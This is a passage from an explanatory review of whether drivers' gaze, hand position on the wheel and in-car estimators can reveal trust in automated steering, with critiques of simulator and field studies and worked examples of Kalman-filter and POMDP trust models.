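With either kind of message, reported trust rose by about a tenth and the time spent watching the road fell by about a third, from 108 seconds to about 73 over ten minutes. Monitoring frequency did not change significantly (p = .41), so measuring frequency alone would have missed the effect on gaze.

Drivers watched less, which fits the idea that trust reduces monitoring. But the messages would have had this effect even if trust had not changed, because a driver who will hear about every obstacle has less need to look for them. Petersen and colleagues also compared averages across the three conditions, which does not show that the drivers whose trust rose most also looked away most.

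The researchers also measured how long drivers waited before taking over, which was 9.9 seconds when the voice gave instructions and 8.0 seconds when it only announced the vehicle. They took the longer wait as a sign of greater trust, but reported trust and gaze hardly differed between these two conditions. A simpler explanation is that drivers waited for the instruction, which came roughly a second before they acted.

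### Gaze without a side task

The newest of these experiments had no side task, which makes it closer to what a Level 2 driver should be doing. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, seated 34 people in a Peugeot 308 facing a panoramic screen. The simulator imitated a Level 3 car on country roads and a highway, with roadworks, traffic jams and several changes of control. At the end, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

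Trust did not predict how people looked through the windscreen. The researchers tested how long, how often and how soon people looked there while the car was driving, while the person was driving, and while control was passing between them. None of the 24 coefficients was significant. With 34 people, the experiment could easily have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.45, but the relationship cannot have been very strong.

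Trust predicted how long people looked at a tablet mounted in the car. In Cai and colleagues' equation for automated driving, the relationship is U-shaped, with both trusting and distrustful people looking at the tablet more than people in between. People whose trust was one standard deviation above average scored 0.20 units higher for time spent looking at the tablet than people with average trust, and those one standard deviation below average scored 0.16 units higher. This doesn't match the paper's conclusion that attention shifts towards the tablet as trust increases, especially at high levels of trust.

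This makes sense because the tablet was the car's own screen, which showed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and a rating of how well the car could perceive its surroundings. Drivers might look at it to check on the car if they distrusted it, or because the road seemed to need no attention if they trusted it. Chance could also have played a part, since about four of the 78 coefficients for trust would be expected to be significant by chance alone and eight were, although seven of those eight concerned the tablet.

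Cai and colleagues also say that trusting drivers paid less attention to the speedometer and the central mirror. Their only evidence is that, during automated driving, people with more trust took longer to first look at the mirror. These drivers did not look at it significantly less often or for significantly less time, and trust did not predict how they looked at the speedometer.

People in this experiment spent about as much time looking through the windscreen when the car was driving as when they were (p = .49). Cai and colleagues cite a study by Pipkorn and others in which the share of gaze on the road fell from 75.4% in manual driving to 41.2% in automated driving. The contrast suggests that measures of monitoring depend heavily on how much else the driver has to look at.

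None of this evidence comes from Level 2 drivers on real roads. The TRID library catalogue lists the experiment by Walker and colleagues under Level 5, full automation, in which nobody has to watch the road. Level 2 drivers must watch it however much they trust the steering, and many cars warn them if they look away. So a Level 2 driver who keeps looking ahead may be worried about the steering or may be following the rules.

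### How people look through a bend

On a straight road, a driver can watch the next few hundred metres by looking in one direction. On a bend, the road two seconds ahead and the road five seconds ahead lie in different directions, so the driver has to choose which to watch.

Researchers describe where a driver looks in terms of time headway, the time the car would take to reach that point. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* that drivers in a bend mostly look at a region one to three seconds ahead. These glances are called guiding fixations because drivers use them to steer. Occasionally, drivers make a look-ahead fixation, a glance further along the bend, which can show them an oncoming car or a second bend straight after the first.

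Psychologists disagree about exactly what drivers look at during guiding fixations. One candidate is the tangent point, where the inside edge of the bend appears to the driver to reverse direction. In a left-hand bend, for example, the left edge line appears to run right and then swing back left.

The direction of the tangent point depends on how sharp the bend is, so a driver who keeps looking at it can sense the curvature from the angle of their gaze. If the inside edge has radius R and the driver is a distance d from it, the angle between straight ahead and the tangent point has a cosine of R / (R + d). For a driver in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, d is 1.75 metres, and the angle is about 6 degrees when R is 300 metres and nearly 11 degrees when R is 100 metres. On the 300-metre bend, the tangent point is 32 metres away. A car at 90 km/h covers that distance in 1.3 seconds, which is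 within the usual range of guiding fixations.

The other candidate is a series of waypoints, places on the road that the driver intends to pass through. The eyes jump to a waypoint, follow it for about 0.4 seconds as it comes closer, then jump to a new one farther ahead. A graph of gaze angle over time therefore has a sawtooth shape.

Mars and Navarro (2012), in *Where We Look When We Drive with or without Active Steering Wheel*, found something in between, with drivers mostly looking about one degree to the road side of the tangent point. This is about half a metre from the edge line, roughly where the car's inner wheels would pass. Mars and Navarro suggest that drivers use the tangent point to find a line they do not want to cross. All of these accounts explain where drivers look by the needs of steering, which matters more for judging trust than which account is right.

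### What changes when the car steers

Four simulator experiments compared gaze in bends under manual and automated steering. Mars and Navarro had 17 people drive a winding road at about 78 km/h. When the car steered, people kept their hands on the moving wheel and had to be ready to avoid unannounced obstacles. They spent slightly less time looking near the tangent point than when they steered themselves, and slightly more time looking far ahead towards the bend's exit.

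Schnebelen, Lappi and colleagues (2019), in *Looking at the Road When Driving Around Bends*, found a much larger change. In the bend itself, the share of gaze that counted as looking ahead was seven times as high when the car steered as when the driver did. Eighteen people drove through six identical 100-metre-radius bends at 60, 75 and 90 km/h, with a computer always controlling the speed. When it also steered, people knew they might have to take over, though they never did. The researchers counted gaze as looking ahead if it was more than 6 or 7 degrees further towards the bend's exit than where drivers typically looked at that point on the road.

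Navarro, Hernout and colleagues (2020), in *On the nature of eye-hand coordination in natural steering behavior*, kept the wheel still while the car steered itself, and told their 18 participants that the car was perfectly reliable. In manual driving, the eyes move towards a bend shortly before the hands turn the wheel. The researchers compared participants' gaze with the wheel movements that the road would have required. Over the whole drive, gaze was about as closely linked to those movements as in manual driving, even though nobody's hands were moving, and it ran further ahead of them than in manual driving.

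Mole and colleagues controlled most carefully for what drivers saw. Twelve people drove round an oval track with 25-metre-radius bends at 29 km/h. In some of the automated laps, the car replayed the person's own earlier steering, so the view was identical and only the task of steering was gone. In others, it replayed the same recording for everyone. In both cases, people looked about 0.2 seconds further ahead than when steering themselves, which is 1.6 metres at that speed. They also followed each waypoint for slightly less time, but the sawtooth pattern remained.

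| Experiment | Bend radius | Measure | Driver steering | Car steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars and Navarro | 100–500 m | Gaze near the tangent point | 72.2% | 67.5% |
| Schnebelen and colleagues | 100 m | Gaze far ahead, approaching the bend | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| Schnebelen and colleagues | 100 m | Gaze far ahead, in the bend | 4.5% | 32.3% |
| Navarro and colleagues | 50–450 m | Lead of gaze over steering | 0.25 s or 0.35 s (the paper gives both) | 0.66 s |
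| Mole and colleagues | 25 m | Typical time headway of gaze | 2.00 s | 2.17 s (own steering), 2.22 s (recording) |

All four studies found that people look further ahead when they do not have to steer, but their results differ on how much further. Mole and colleagues point out that their track was bare and repetitive, so people had little to anticipate. Schnebelen and colleagues used a road with a variety of bends, where drivers could learn something new by looking ahead. If that explains the difference, gaze depends on how predictable the road is as well as on who is steering.

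Drivers also differed in how far ahead they looked. In Mole's experiment, eight of 11 people looked further ahead during the replay than in manual driving, and further still during the recording, but two did the opposite. Some data were missing for one of those two, and the other often glanced down close to the car, perhaps at the steering wheel. A measure that treats looking far ahead as a sign of a particular level of trust would be wrong for some drivers because of such habits.

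The simulated steering was also better than anything on the market. A bend with a 100-metre radius requires a sideways acceleration of 4.3 m/s² at 75 km/h and 6.3 m/s² at 90 km/h, both well above the UN limit of 3 m/s² for lane centring. Schnebelen's drivers supervised a car that could take any bend, and they could not feel how hard it cornered because the simulator did not move. This may be why speed had no significant effect on where they looked, although they switched between near and far points more often at higher speeds.

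### Why the same glance can mean different things

The four experiments show how much gaze changes for reasons other than trust, but none tested whether gaze in the bends varied with trust. When Schnebelen's participants steered by hand, they directed 8.4% of their gaze far ahead before the bend and 4.5% in it. They had no automated steering to trust or distrust then, so the demands of driving must account for the change.

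This is another reason to doubt that drivers in the German track test looked up from their phones before a curve because the steering worried them. Drivers look at upcoming bends early whether or not they trust the car.

Comparing manual and automated driving on the same stretch of road helps separate the effect of automation from that of the bend. In Schnebelen's experiment, the share of gaze directed far ahead fell by 3.9 percentage points between the approach and the bend when people steered, and rose by 14.6 points when the car did. The effect of automation was 18.5 points larger in the bend than before it. This difference does not measure trust, because people who don't have to steer are free to look elsewhere. To isolate trust, researchers would have to compare people who trust the steering with people who don't, on the same bend at the same speed, or compare the same people before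 and after the steering fails there.

It is unclear which way the difference should go. A driver who looks towards the exit of a bend may be relaxed about the next two seconds because the car is handling them, or may be checking for the place where the car will fail to steer properly. Schnebelen and colleagues similarly note that looking further ahead could mean better awareness of the situation or partial disengagement from driving. In 20 of the 324 bends that the car steered through, people looked only far ahead from the entrance until halfway round. They might have spotted a hazard early, but they were not looking at the part of the road they would have needed to see in order to steer.

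Simple definitions of "looking at the road" can also misclassify glances on bends. Suppose a driver counts as watching the road whenever their gaze is within 10 degrees of straight ahead. On a straight, every glance along the road qualifies. On a bend with a 100-metre radius at 60 km/h, a point two seconds ahead is 9.5 degrees to one side, which just qualifies, but a point four seconds ahead is at 19 degrees. A careful look at the end of the bend would therefore count as looking away. A researcher who took low monitoring as a sign of high trust would then mistake the most cautious drivers for the most trusting.

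The effect of automation on gaze also depends on the part of the bend. In Navarro's experiment, gaze followed the required steering equally well in manual and automated driving during the first half of each bend. In the second half, the match was about half as strong when the car was steering (an average correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.25 in manual driving). A researcher who sampled only one half could therefore miss the effect of automation or mistake it for a sign that drivers had stopped supervising.

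### Side tasks, tiredness and looking without attending

Side tasks affect where drivers look on every kind of road. Petersen's drivers watched the road less than a fifth of the time, but they were competing for money on a touchscreen. In the German track test, how often people looked up depended on whether they were reading or typing, and the difference did not match what their reported trust would predict. Using gaze to compare trust across roads therefore requires the same task on each road, but drivers in everyday traffic tend to choose when to pick up their phones. If they wait for the straights, their gaze will differ between straights and bends partly because they are doing different things.

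Tiredness and boredom can look like growing trust. Schnebelen and colleagues cite two experiments in which drivers reacted more slowly to events the longer they drove with automation. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, drivers checked less often as their trust grew during the session, but people may also check less because an hour of uneventful driving has dulled their attention. The difference matters on a bend, because a driver who trusts the car on good grounds may still look up when the road starts to turn, while a drowsy driver may not notice the turn.

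An eye tracker records where drivers look, not what they take in. Some drivers have crashed while looking straight at the hazard. Schnebelen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looked further ahead when the car was steering, but drove worse when they had to avoid an unexpected obstacle.

Mole and colleagues propose a way to detect drivers who are not supervising the car. If drivers look at the road in much the same way when only monitoring the car as when driving it, a large departure from their manual gaze pattern suggests that something else is occupying them. This method would automatically account for the shape of the bend, unlike a fixed zone or a single monitoring ratio.

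An unusual gaze pattern would be a good reason to suspect that a driver has stopped supervising, but a normal one would be weak evidence that they are ready to steer. People's eyes tend to follow motion even when they are watching a film, and Mole and colleagues accept that the moving scene may produce much of the sawtooth pattern. If so, a daydreaming driver could follow one waypoint after another through a bend without paying attention to whether the car is holding its lane.

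## What do hands on the wheel reveal about trust?

What drivers do with their hands is a weak guide to their trust, because it depends so much on what the car requires. In a 2025 simulator experiment, the height of drivers' hands on the wheel did not match how much they said they trusted the automation. No published study seems to compare hand positions on bends and straight roads during Level 2 driving.

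Drivers who trust the steering are expected to let go of the wheel, just as they are expected to watch the road less. But holding the wheel takes less effort than watching the road, since a driver can do it while reading a message. Some drivers who trust the steering completely will therefore keep holding the wheel, out of habit or to avoid warnings.

### How cars and researchers detect hands

Many cars measure steering torque, the twisting force on the wheel, to work out whether the driver is holding it. The 2017 Volvo S90 tells the driver to steer when its torque sensors have detected no hands for an extended period (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024, *Rinse and repeat*). Hands that rest on the wheel without turning it produce almost no torque, so the car can miss them, especially on a straight road, where the driver has little to correct. In a bend, the driver's torque mixes with forces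 from the steering motor and the tyres.

Touch sensors in the rim usually detect the small electrical change that a nearby hand causes. They can register a still hand that a torque sensor would miss, but they do not show whether the driver is ready to steer.

Researchers mostly use video to track whether drivers' hands are on the wheel. In the MIT study of Super Cruise, Gershon and colleagues recorded 30 frames a second, and coders labelled each frame as showing no hands, one hand or two hands on the wheel. Video cannot show how firmly a driver grips, and it is sometimes hard to interpret. Reagan and colleagues' coders struggled when a driver's clothes blended into the car's interior. They also found one participant steering with a leg for more than 20 seconds at a time, which they counted as hands on the wheel.

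Software can do the coding, but it may have to estimate where the hand is. The method in *Looking at Hands in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) finds the elbow and wrist, then extends the line from elbow to wrist by a quarter of its length to approximate the hand's position. This estimate is too rough to distinguish a hand on the rim from one hovering just above it.

### Why high hands might mean low trust

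In manual driving, people tend to hold the wheel higher when the road seems riskier. Walton, Thomas and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of better road delineation*, observed 2,896 drivers near Wellington, New Zealand, and counted the hands on the top half of each wheel. In the wet, 53% of drivers had both hands there, which was at least twice as likely as in dry conditions. At one site, after brighter markings replaced faded ones, the share of drivers with both hands there at night fell by about 11 percentage points, or more than a third.

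Hardly any of these cars probably had automated steering, so the drivers' hands reflected the road or their own habits. Habit matters a lot. In earlier observations that Walton and colleagues summarise, 38% of women but only 19% of men had both hands on the top half of the wheel. The difference by speed limit was much smaller, with 27% in 100 km/h zones and 20% in 50 km/h zones. The researchers use the method to compare groups of drivers and make no claim about what one person's hand position means.

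Yu, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement and prediction of driver trust in automated vehicle technologies*, applied the idea to driver assistance on public roads. They sorted drivers into three groups by level of trust. Those with lower trust tended to hold the top of the wheel, those with medium trust the middle, and those with higher trust the bottom. A model that combined hand movements with age, gender and type of system predicted trust with about 80% accuracy.

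This is the best evidence that hand height reflects trust, but it is hard to apply to Level 2 because the drivers used lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance and still had to steer. Yu and colleagues also formed the trust groups partly from how often people used such systems, which measures reliance rather than trust.

### Hands and ratings in a simulator

In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) tested whether drivers' hand behavior matched their trust ratings during automated driving. The simulator behaved the same way for all 25 participants. The researchers told the Level 2 group to watch the road with their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake, and the Level 3 group only to be ready to take over on request.

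Each person went through eight near misses at junctions and highway merges, half of them with something hiding the other vehicle. From video, the researchers scored hand position on a five-point scale:

1. Both hands resting off the wheel.
2. At least one hand hovering over the wheel and none on it.
3. At least one hand on the low part of the wheel and none higher.
4. At least one hand on the middle part and none at the top.
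5. At least one hand at the top.

The researchers scored each scenario at five moments, from 1.5 seconds before the collision alert to half a second after it, and interpreted hands placed higher on the wheel as a sign of less trust.

| Measure | Level 2 group | Level 3 group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position (higher means less trust) | 3.60 | 2.45 | p = .007 |
| Trust questionnaire by Jian and others | 3.56 | 3.70 | Not significant |
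| Trust questionnaire by Chancey and others | 6.88 | 8.53 | p = .19 |

The Level 2 group held the wheel much higher but did not report significantly less trust. Within each group, hand position was also unrelated to the ratings, except that people in the Level 3 group with higher hands reported less distrust (r = −.65). This is the opposite of the scale's premise that higher hands indicate less trust.

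Petkac and colleagues suggest that drivers' hands may reveal something about trust that questionnaires miss, perhaps because people's memories of the drive had faded by the time they answered. The instructions are a simpler explanation, since a driver who trusted the car completely but kept their hands on the wheel as instructed would score at least 3. The researchers acknowledge that compliance may have affected the results, but they say this about the Level 3 group's instructions.

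The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. The Level 2 group's trust was lower by roughly half a standard deviation on the Chancey questionnaire, and a study of 25 people could easily fail to confirm a difference of that size.

The researchers also report that drivers raised their hands as the danger approached, and conclude that trust was falling. But the timing accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in hand position. The published p-value of .03 also seems to come from an uncorrected test; with the correction the researchers describe, it would be about .08.

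### Four weeks with a Volvo

If drivers let go of the wheel as they come to trust the steering, they should drive hands-free more often as they gain experience. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found such an increase among ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel or handle electronics, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

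*Rinse and repeat* reanalysed this group together with two later ones, 29 drivers in all. Volvo dealers updated the software between groups. The table covers driving above 25 mph on limited-access roads with Pilot Assist on. The minutes are the hands-free share multiplied by the hours driven.

| Group | Hands-free, weeks 1–2 | Hands-free, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| A: original software | 0.5% (half a minute) | 6.2% (4 minutes) |
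| B: after one update | 0.1% (9 seconds) | 0.0% |
| C: after two updates | 1.5% (16 minutes) | 2.0% (9 minutes) |

The increase in the original group is large in relative terms but is based on only about four minutes of hands-free driving. Group B almost never let go of the wheel. Group C let go from the start, with no significant change later. Without automation, Group C had their hands off the wheel only 0.1% of the time.

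The researchers interpreted the original increase as a sign that drivers had come to trust the system. That could be right for group A, but they did not analyze how hand placement related to trust ratings, and the other groups do not show the same pattern. Drivers' experience also changed because the first update kept the steering active through more curves and tunnels and the second made the hands-on warning more urgent. Group C also drove much more than the other groups and received different training.

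Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, give another reason to doubt that hands leave the wheel only as trust grows. Among 16 Tesla owners, the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32% immediately after they switched Autopilot on and then stayed up. Their trust cannot have grown much in the moment it took to switch Autopilot on, though they may already have trusted it. They could let go because the car was now steering.

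Holding the wheel is not good evidence of attention either. Group B held the wheel almost constantly, yet in the last two weeks they spent 24.7% of their time with Pilot Assist on tasks such as eating, grooming or using a phone, up from 7.4%. A sensor in the wheel would not have detected this. *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues, 2018) likewise found no relation between where 16 Tesla owners looked and whether they held the wheel. Some owners mostly kept their hands on the wheel and the others mostly kept them off, which looks more like habit than a response to each stretch of road.

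### When the car allows hands-free driving

Super Cruise permits hands-free driving and monitors the direction of the driver's head. In the ten seconds before the system disengaged itself, drivers studied by Gershon and colleagues had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time and both hands on it only 3% of the time. Gershon and colleagues extend this result to all driving with Super Cruise, but coders examined only the periods around disengagements, which may not be typical.

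The highest figure for any Volvo group was 6.2%. The Cadillac drivers may have trusted their car's steering more, but the cars' different rules alone could produce a large difference, since the Volvo prompted drivers to put their hands back on the wheel and the Cadillac did not.

The hands-free share fell to 21% shortly after the Cadillac's system disengaged. Drivers who had been driving hands-free took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on the wheel. The researchers did not look at how the driving context, such as the shape of the road, affected these responses.

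*Level 2 hands-off* (2023) examined whether drivers who take their hands off the wheel also stop supervising the car. VDA, the German carmakers' association, commissioned the study from the engineering company fka, which produced it with two universities. Between August 2021 and November 2022, the researchers ran a field test around Munich, four simulator studies and a survey of experienced users. They compared hands-free systems that monitor the driver's gaze with ordinary Level 2 systems that check for hands on the wheel.

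Drivers who take their hands off the wheel have not necessarily stopped supervising. Drivers of the hands-free systems watched the road at least as much as the other drivers and took no longer to intervene when the system reached its limits. Misuse did not increase as long as the car monitored their gaze.

However, the systems differed in gaze monitoring as well as in whether drivers could let go of the wheel. The monitoring may have kept drivers' eyes on the road and offset any harm from letting go, so the result does not show that hands-free driving would be harmless without it. The result also does not conflict with the 0.6-second delay in the Cadillac, because Gershon and colleagues compared hand positions within a single system.

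### Owners who misread the rules

Drivers can also let go because they wrongly think the car allows it. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 American owners of cars with partial automation for IIHS between August 2023 and March 2024. Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel, while GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving on certain roads.

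| | Tesla | Nissan | GM | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended hands-free use allowed? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Owners who thought they could let go for 30 seconds or longer | 45% | 38% | 34% | 47% |
| Owners who said they drove hands-free most or all of the time | 30% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| Owners who would have no hands on the wheel on a quiet highway | 7% | 4% | 9% | 11% |

More Tesla owners than GM owners thought they could let go of the wheel for half a minute, although only GM's system allowed it. A Tesla owner who lets go may believe the system allows it, and a GM owner who holds on may think the car requires it, so neither behavior reveals much about trust.

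Owners sometimes let go even when they think the system steers better with their hands on the wheel. Among those who drove hands-free most or all of the time, 44% held this view, and 40% thought it steered better with their hands off.

Drivers' answers about where they keep their hands are not very consistent. A third of Nissan owners said they usually drove hands-free, but when shown a video of an empty highway, only 4% said they would have no hands on the wheel. People may describe good intentions when they picture a particular scene. In one of the New Zealand studies, drivers said they typically kept 1.7 hands on the top half of the wheel, on average, while observers counted 1.0.

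Mueller and colleagues also showed videos in which the car passed a pickup with a trailer that hugged the lane line or swerved. The share of owners who would have both hands on the wheel rose from 61–70% on the empty highway to 73–80% beside the swerving trailer. The share who felt extremely comfortable with the system steering fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in every group. Here both changes were in the expected direction, but the danger came from another driver, not from a bend the car could not handle.

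### What a study of hands on bends would need

Some drivers prepare their hands for bends because they distrust the automated steering. One Tesla owner told Nordhoff and De Winter that Autopilot did not turn sharply enough, so they felt anxious before sharp turns and usually took over the steering. Another warned new users of Tesla's beta software to keep their hands in place because the car could lurch out of a turn lane.

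The closest quantitative study concerns touchscreens. Ebel and Lingenfelder (2022), in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, analysed 10,139 sequences of real driving and found that road curvature affected how drivers used and looked at the screen, though the level of automation had a larger effect. A driver using the screen has at least one hand off the wheel, but the study does not show whether the other hand was on it.

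The MIT trial could provide a start, since the Volvos recorded both their location and the drivers' hands, and Hu and colleagues have used data from the same field test to study curves. But all three groups together produced only about half an hour of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist, so very little of it would have been on sharp bends.

A larger study would have to allow for the steering wheel's rotation. A car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase might have a steering wheel that turns 15 degrees for every degree at the front wheels. On a bend with a 100-metre radius, that steering wheel would turn about 25 degrees, almost as far as from 9 to 10 on a clock face. A hand resting on the rim would move up or down with it, depending on the direction of the bend, so the hand-height score could change even if the driver did nothing.

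Drivers who switch off lane centring before a bend could distort the results further. Suppose 100 drivers are using it on a straight road, 30 of them hands-free. Before a sharp bend, 40 wary drivers who are holding the wheel switch it off. If the others change nothing, 30 of the remaining 60 are hands-free. The share has risen from 30% to 50%, which makes it look as if drivers trusted the steering more on the bend. To avoid this error, researchers would have to follow the same drivers and count those who switched off.

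Researchers would also need to record every hands-on warning, because a driver who takes the wheel just after one is probably responding to it. As with gaze, they should keep speed, traffic and side tasks similar on bends and straights, and compare automated with manual driving on the same bends. They would also have to ask drivers how far they trusted the steering on each bend, since otherwise they could not tell distrust from ordinary caution.

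A study of what hands on the wheel reveal about trust would work best in a car that allows hands-free driving, because its drivers can choose whether to hold the wheel. But Super Cruise, a hands-free system in the MIT study, worked only on highways, which have few bends sharp enough to test it.

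## Can a car estimate its driver's trust while driving?

A car can make a rough estimate of its driver's trust, at least in a simulator, where researchers have done most of the testing. One well-documented estimator for Level 3 driving had a typical error of up to 20 points on a 100-point scale. The main estimators also don't account for how sharply the road curves, so ordinary attention to a curve can look like distrust.

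A car has to infer how much its driver trusts it from what the driver does, because asking drivers to rate their trust every minute would be annoying and possibly dangerous.

### How to estimate something hidden

Engineers often have to track a quantity they cannot observe directly. They start with a rule for how it changes. For trust, a simple version is

trust after the event = a × trust before + b × event + random change,

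where a is the share of earlier trust that carries over and b is the effect of an event, such as a false alarm. They also need a rule that links trust to something the car can measure, such as how much the driver looks at the road.

The car uses the first rule to predict trust and the second to work out what level of trust the driver's behaviour suggests. It then combines the two:

new estimate = prediction + K × (trust suggested by behaviour − prediction).

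K, called the gain, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how uncertain the prediction and the new reading are. Suppose the predicted trust is 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reading from the driver's gaze is 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.2. K is then 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 0.60 − 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.56. It takes several readings in the same direction to change the estimate much, so one odd reading has little effect.

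This method is called a Kalman filter. It works best when both rules are linear and the errors follow a bell curve, neither of which is certain for trust.

### Tracking trust through alarms and side tasks

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) lists ten earlier estimators of trust, workload and similar states. One, from the University of Michigan, uses a Kalman filter to estimate trust in a simulated Level 3 car. Eighty people each drove once on a straight road and once on a curvy one. The car kept its lane and speed but could not steer around abandoned vehicles, so it had to warn the driver about them.

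Each drive contained 12 events. At each one, the car correctly announced an obstacle, gave a false alarm or missed an obstacle. The rule for how trust changes is

T(k+1) = a × T(k) + b₁L + b₂F + b₃M + random change,

where T(k) is trust at event k. L is 1 for a correct alarm, F is 1 for a false alarm and M is 1 for a miss; otherwise they are 0. The filter compares the prediction with three signals: the share of time the driver looks at a letter-search task, the share of time the automation is on, and the points the driver earns per second on the task. It treats each signal as proportional to trust, plus noise.

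The Michigan researchers fitted the model to 76 drivers and tested it on the other four. Its root-mean-square error was below 10 points for one of these drivers and below 20 for the other three.

Those errors are large compared with the changes the filter was supposed to track. After an event, drivers rated the change in their trust on a five-step scale from a significant decrease to a significant increase. The researchers counted each step as 3 points and worked backwards from a questionnaire at the end of the drive, so one event could change the recorded trust by at most 6 points.

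The filter's trust estimate can also move in the wrong direction. After one false alarm, a test driver reported less trust but used the automation more and looked more at the side task, so the estimate rose. The three signals are less independent than the model assumes. Drivers were allowed to do the side task only while the automation was on, so anyone who switched it off also lost screen time and points.

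Half the drives were on a curvy road, but the model has no term for road shape. One test driver reported steadier trust on the straight road, which was their second drive. The researchers suggested that this driver might have perceived less risk there or got used to the system by then.

### When estimated trust is just reliance

In *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) built a model to determine when a car should highlight other cars and pedestrians for its driver during hands-off Level 2 driving in a city. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes how a hidden state changes, what signs it gives, and which actions produce the best result.

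In this model, trust is either low or high, and so is the driver's workload. The car keeps a probability for each state and updates it after every observation:

new probability of a state ∝ predicted probability of the state × probability of the observation in that state.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The car then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Akash and colleagues assumed that trust affects only whether the driver relies on the automation, and that workload affects only where the driver looks. They estimated the probabilities from data on ten people who supervised a simulated car at a series of junctions.

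In the fitted model, a driver with low trust never relies on the automation, and one with high trust almost always does. Whenever the automation is on, the model therefore multiplies the predicted probability of low trust by zero and estimates high trust with complete certainty. It does this even for a nervous driver who keeps the system on through a bend with both hands ready to take over.

The "trust" in this model is little more than another name for reliance, because the researchers defined high trust as the state in which people were more likely to rely on the automation. They did not fit it to drivers' trust ratings. The model also uses gaze as a sign of workload, whereas the Michigan filter treats looking at the side task as a sign of trust.

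### A separate model for each driver

People differ in how they use a rating scale and in what makes them take over. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, therefore fitted a separate model to each of 16 drivers in a Level 3 simulator. It tracks trust T, perceived risk R and workload W once a second:

T(k+1) = a₁T(k) + b₁d(k) + c₁

R(k+1) = a₂R(k) + b₂d(k) + c₂

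W(k+1) = a₃W(k) + b₃d(k) + c₃

Here d is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere, and c is a constant. The model gives each driver separate thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload. It predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold, or if perceived risk is below its threshold. It has 12 parameters per driver, nine in the equations and the three thresholds. Unlike Akash's model, it allows a driver with little trust to use the automation, for example because the road seems safe.

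Drivers rated all three states from 0 to 100 when the car stopped at certain junctions. For nine of the 16 drivers, the model's typical error was no more than 10 points for each state. For 13, it correctly predicted more than 80% of the time whether the automation was on.

That second result is less impressive than it looks, because a prediction can score highly when the driver rarely switches automation on or off. For four drivers, the predicted use of automation never changed. This constant prediction was always right for two of them, who evidently never switched, and right 90% of the time for a third.

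Predicting new data was harder. The researchers took seven drivers whom the model fitted well, refitted it to the first half of each drive and tested it on the second. Its accuracy in predicting automation use ranged from 36% to 100% across drivers and exceeded 80% for four of them. The automation never made an error in this experiment, so the model doesn't cover how a failure would change trust.

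The equations could represent bends if d marked them instead of roadworks. In an invented example, a₁ is 0.98, b₁ is −0.004 and c₁ is 0.016. Trust then settles at 0.016 / 0.02 = 0.8 on a straight road and would settle at 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.6 in an endless bend. But after an 11-second bend it has fallen only to 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.98¹¹, or 0.76. A model in which trust changes this slowly describes a settled attitude better than a moment of doubt. In the real data, the drivers' values of a₁ were close to 1, and perceived risk typically changed faster than trust.

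Jeevanandam and Jain's 2026 estimator uses the driver's ratings and use of the automation to estimate a range of possible states instead of single values. It assumes only that errors stay within certain bounds, not that they follow a bell curve. Their experiment had 20 drivers, but they excluded five, including three who did not switch the automation on or off during the part of the drive used to fit the model.

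For 11 drivers, the estimated range was consistent with at least 75% of the ratings in the test part of the drive. This is easier to achieve with a wide range, and two of the four drivers with perfect consistency had ranges that covered, on average, more than a third of all possible states. The result was much better for another of the four, whose range covered only 0.4%.

The estimator was also moderately good at predicting whether the automation would be on a minute later. It scored 0.82 on average, on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for a more conventional method. These predictions used the known positions of the roadworks, much as a real car could use a map of upcoming bends. However, drivers still had to rate their trust from time to time, which a practical system would try to avoid.

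### What an accuracy of 86% measures

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly better result in *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*. Thirty-six people drove through a simulated roundabout with a system whose warnings could come at the wrong time. Trust rose over time in the group that experienced small timing errors and fell in the group that experienced larger ones. A machine-learning model predicted trust with 86.42% accuracy from demographic data and the vehicle's movements.

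The model classified about 86% of cases correctly. This accuracy figure does not measure how far a driver's trust was from the level the system deserved. It also concerns trust in warnings, not in automated steering, so we cannot use it to judge how well a car could estimate trust in its lane centring on a bend.

The movement data may reflect bad warnings as much as trust. A late warning can make a driver brake hard and also lower their trust in the system. A model could predict trust fairly well in this experiment by detecting hard braking, but fail when drivers brake hard for other reasons, such as a sharp bend.

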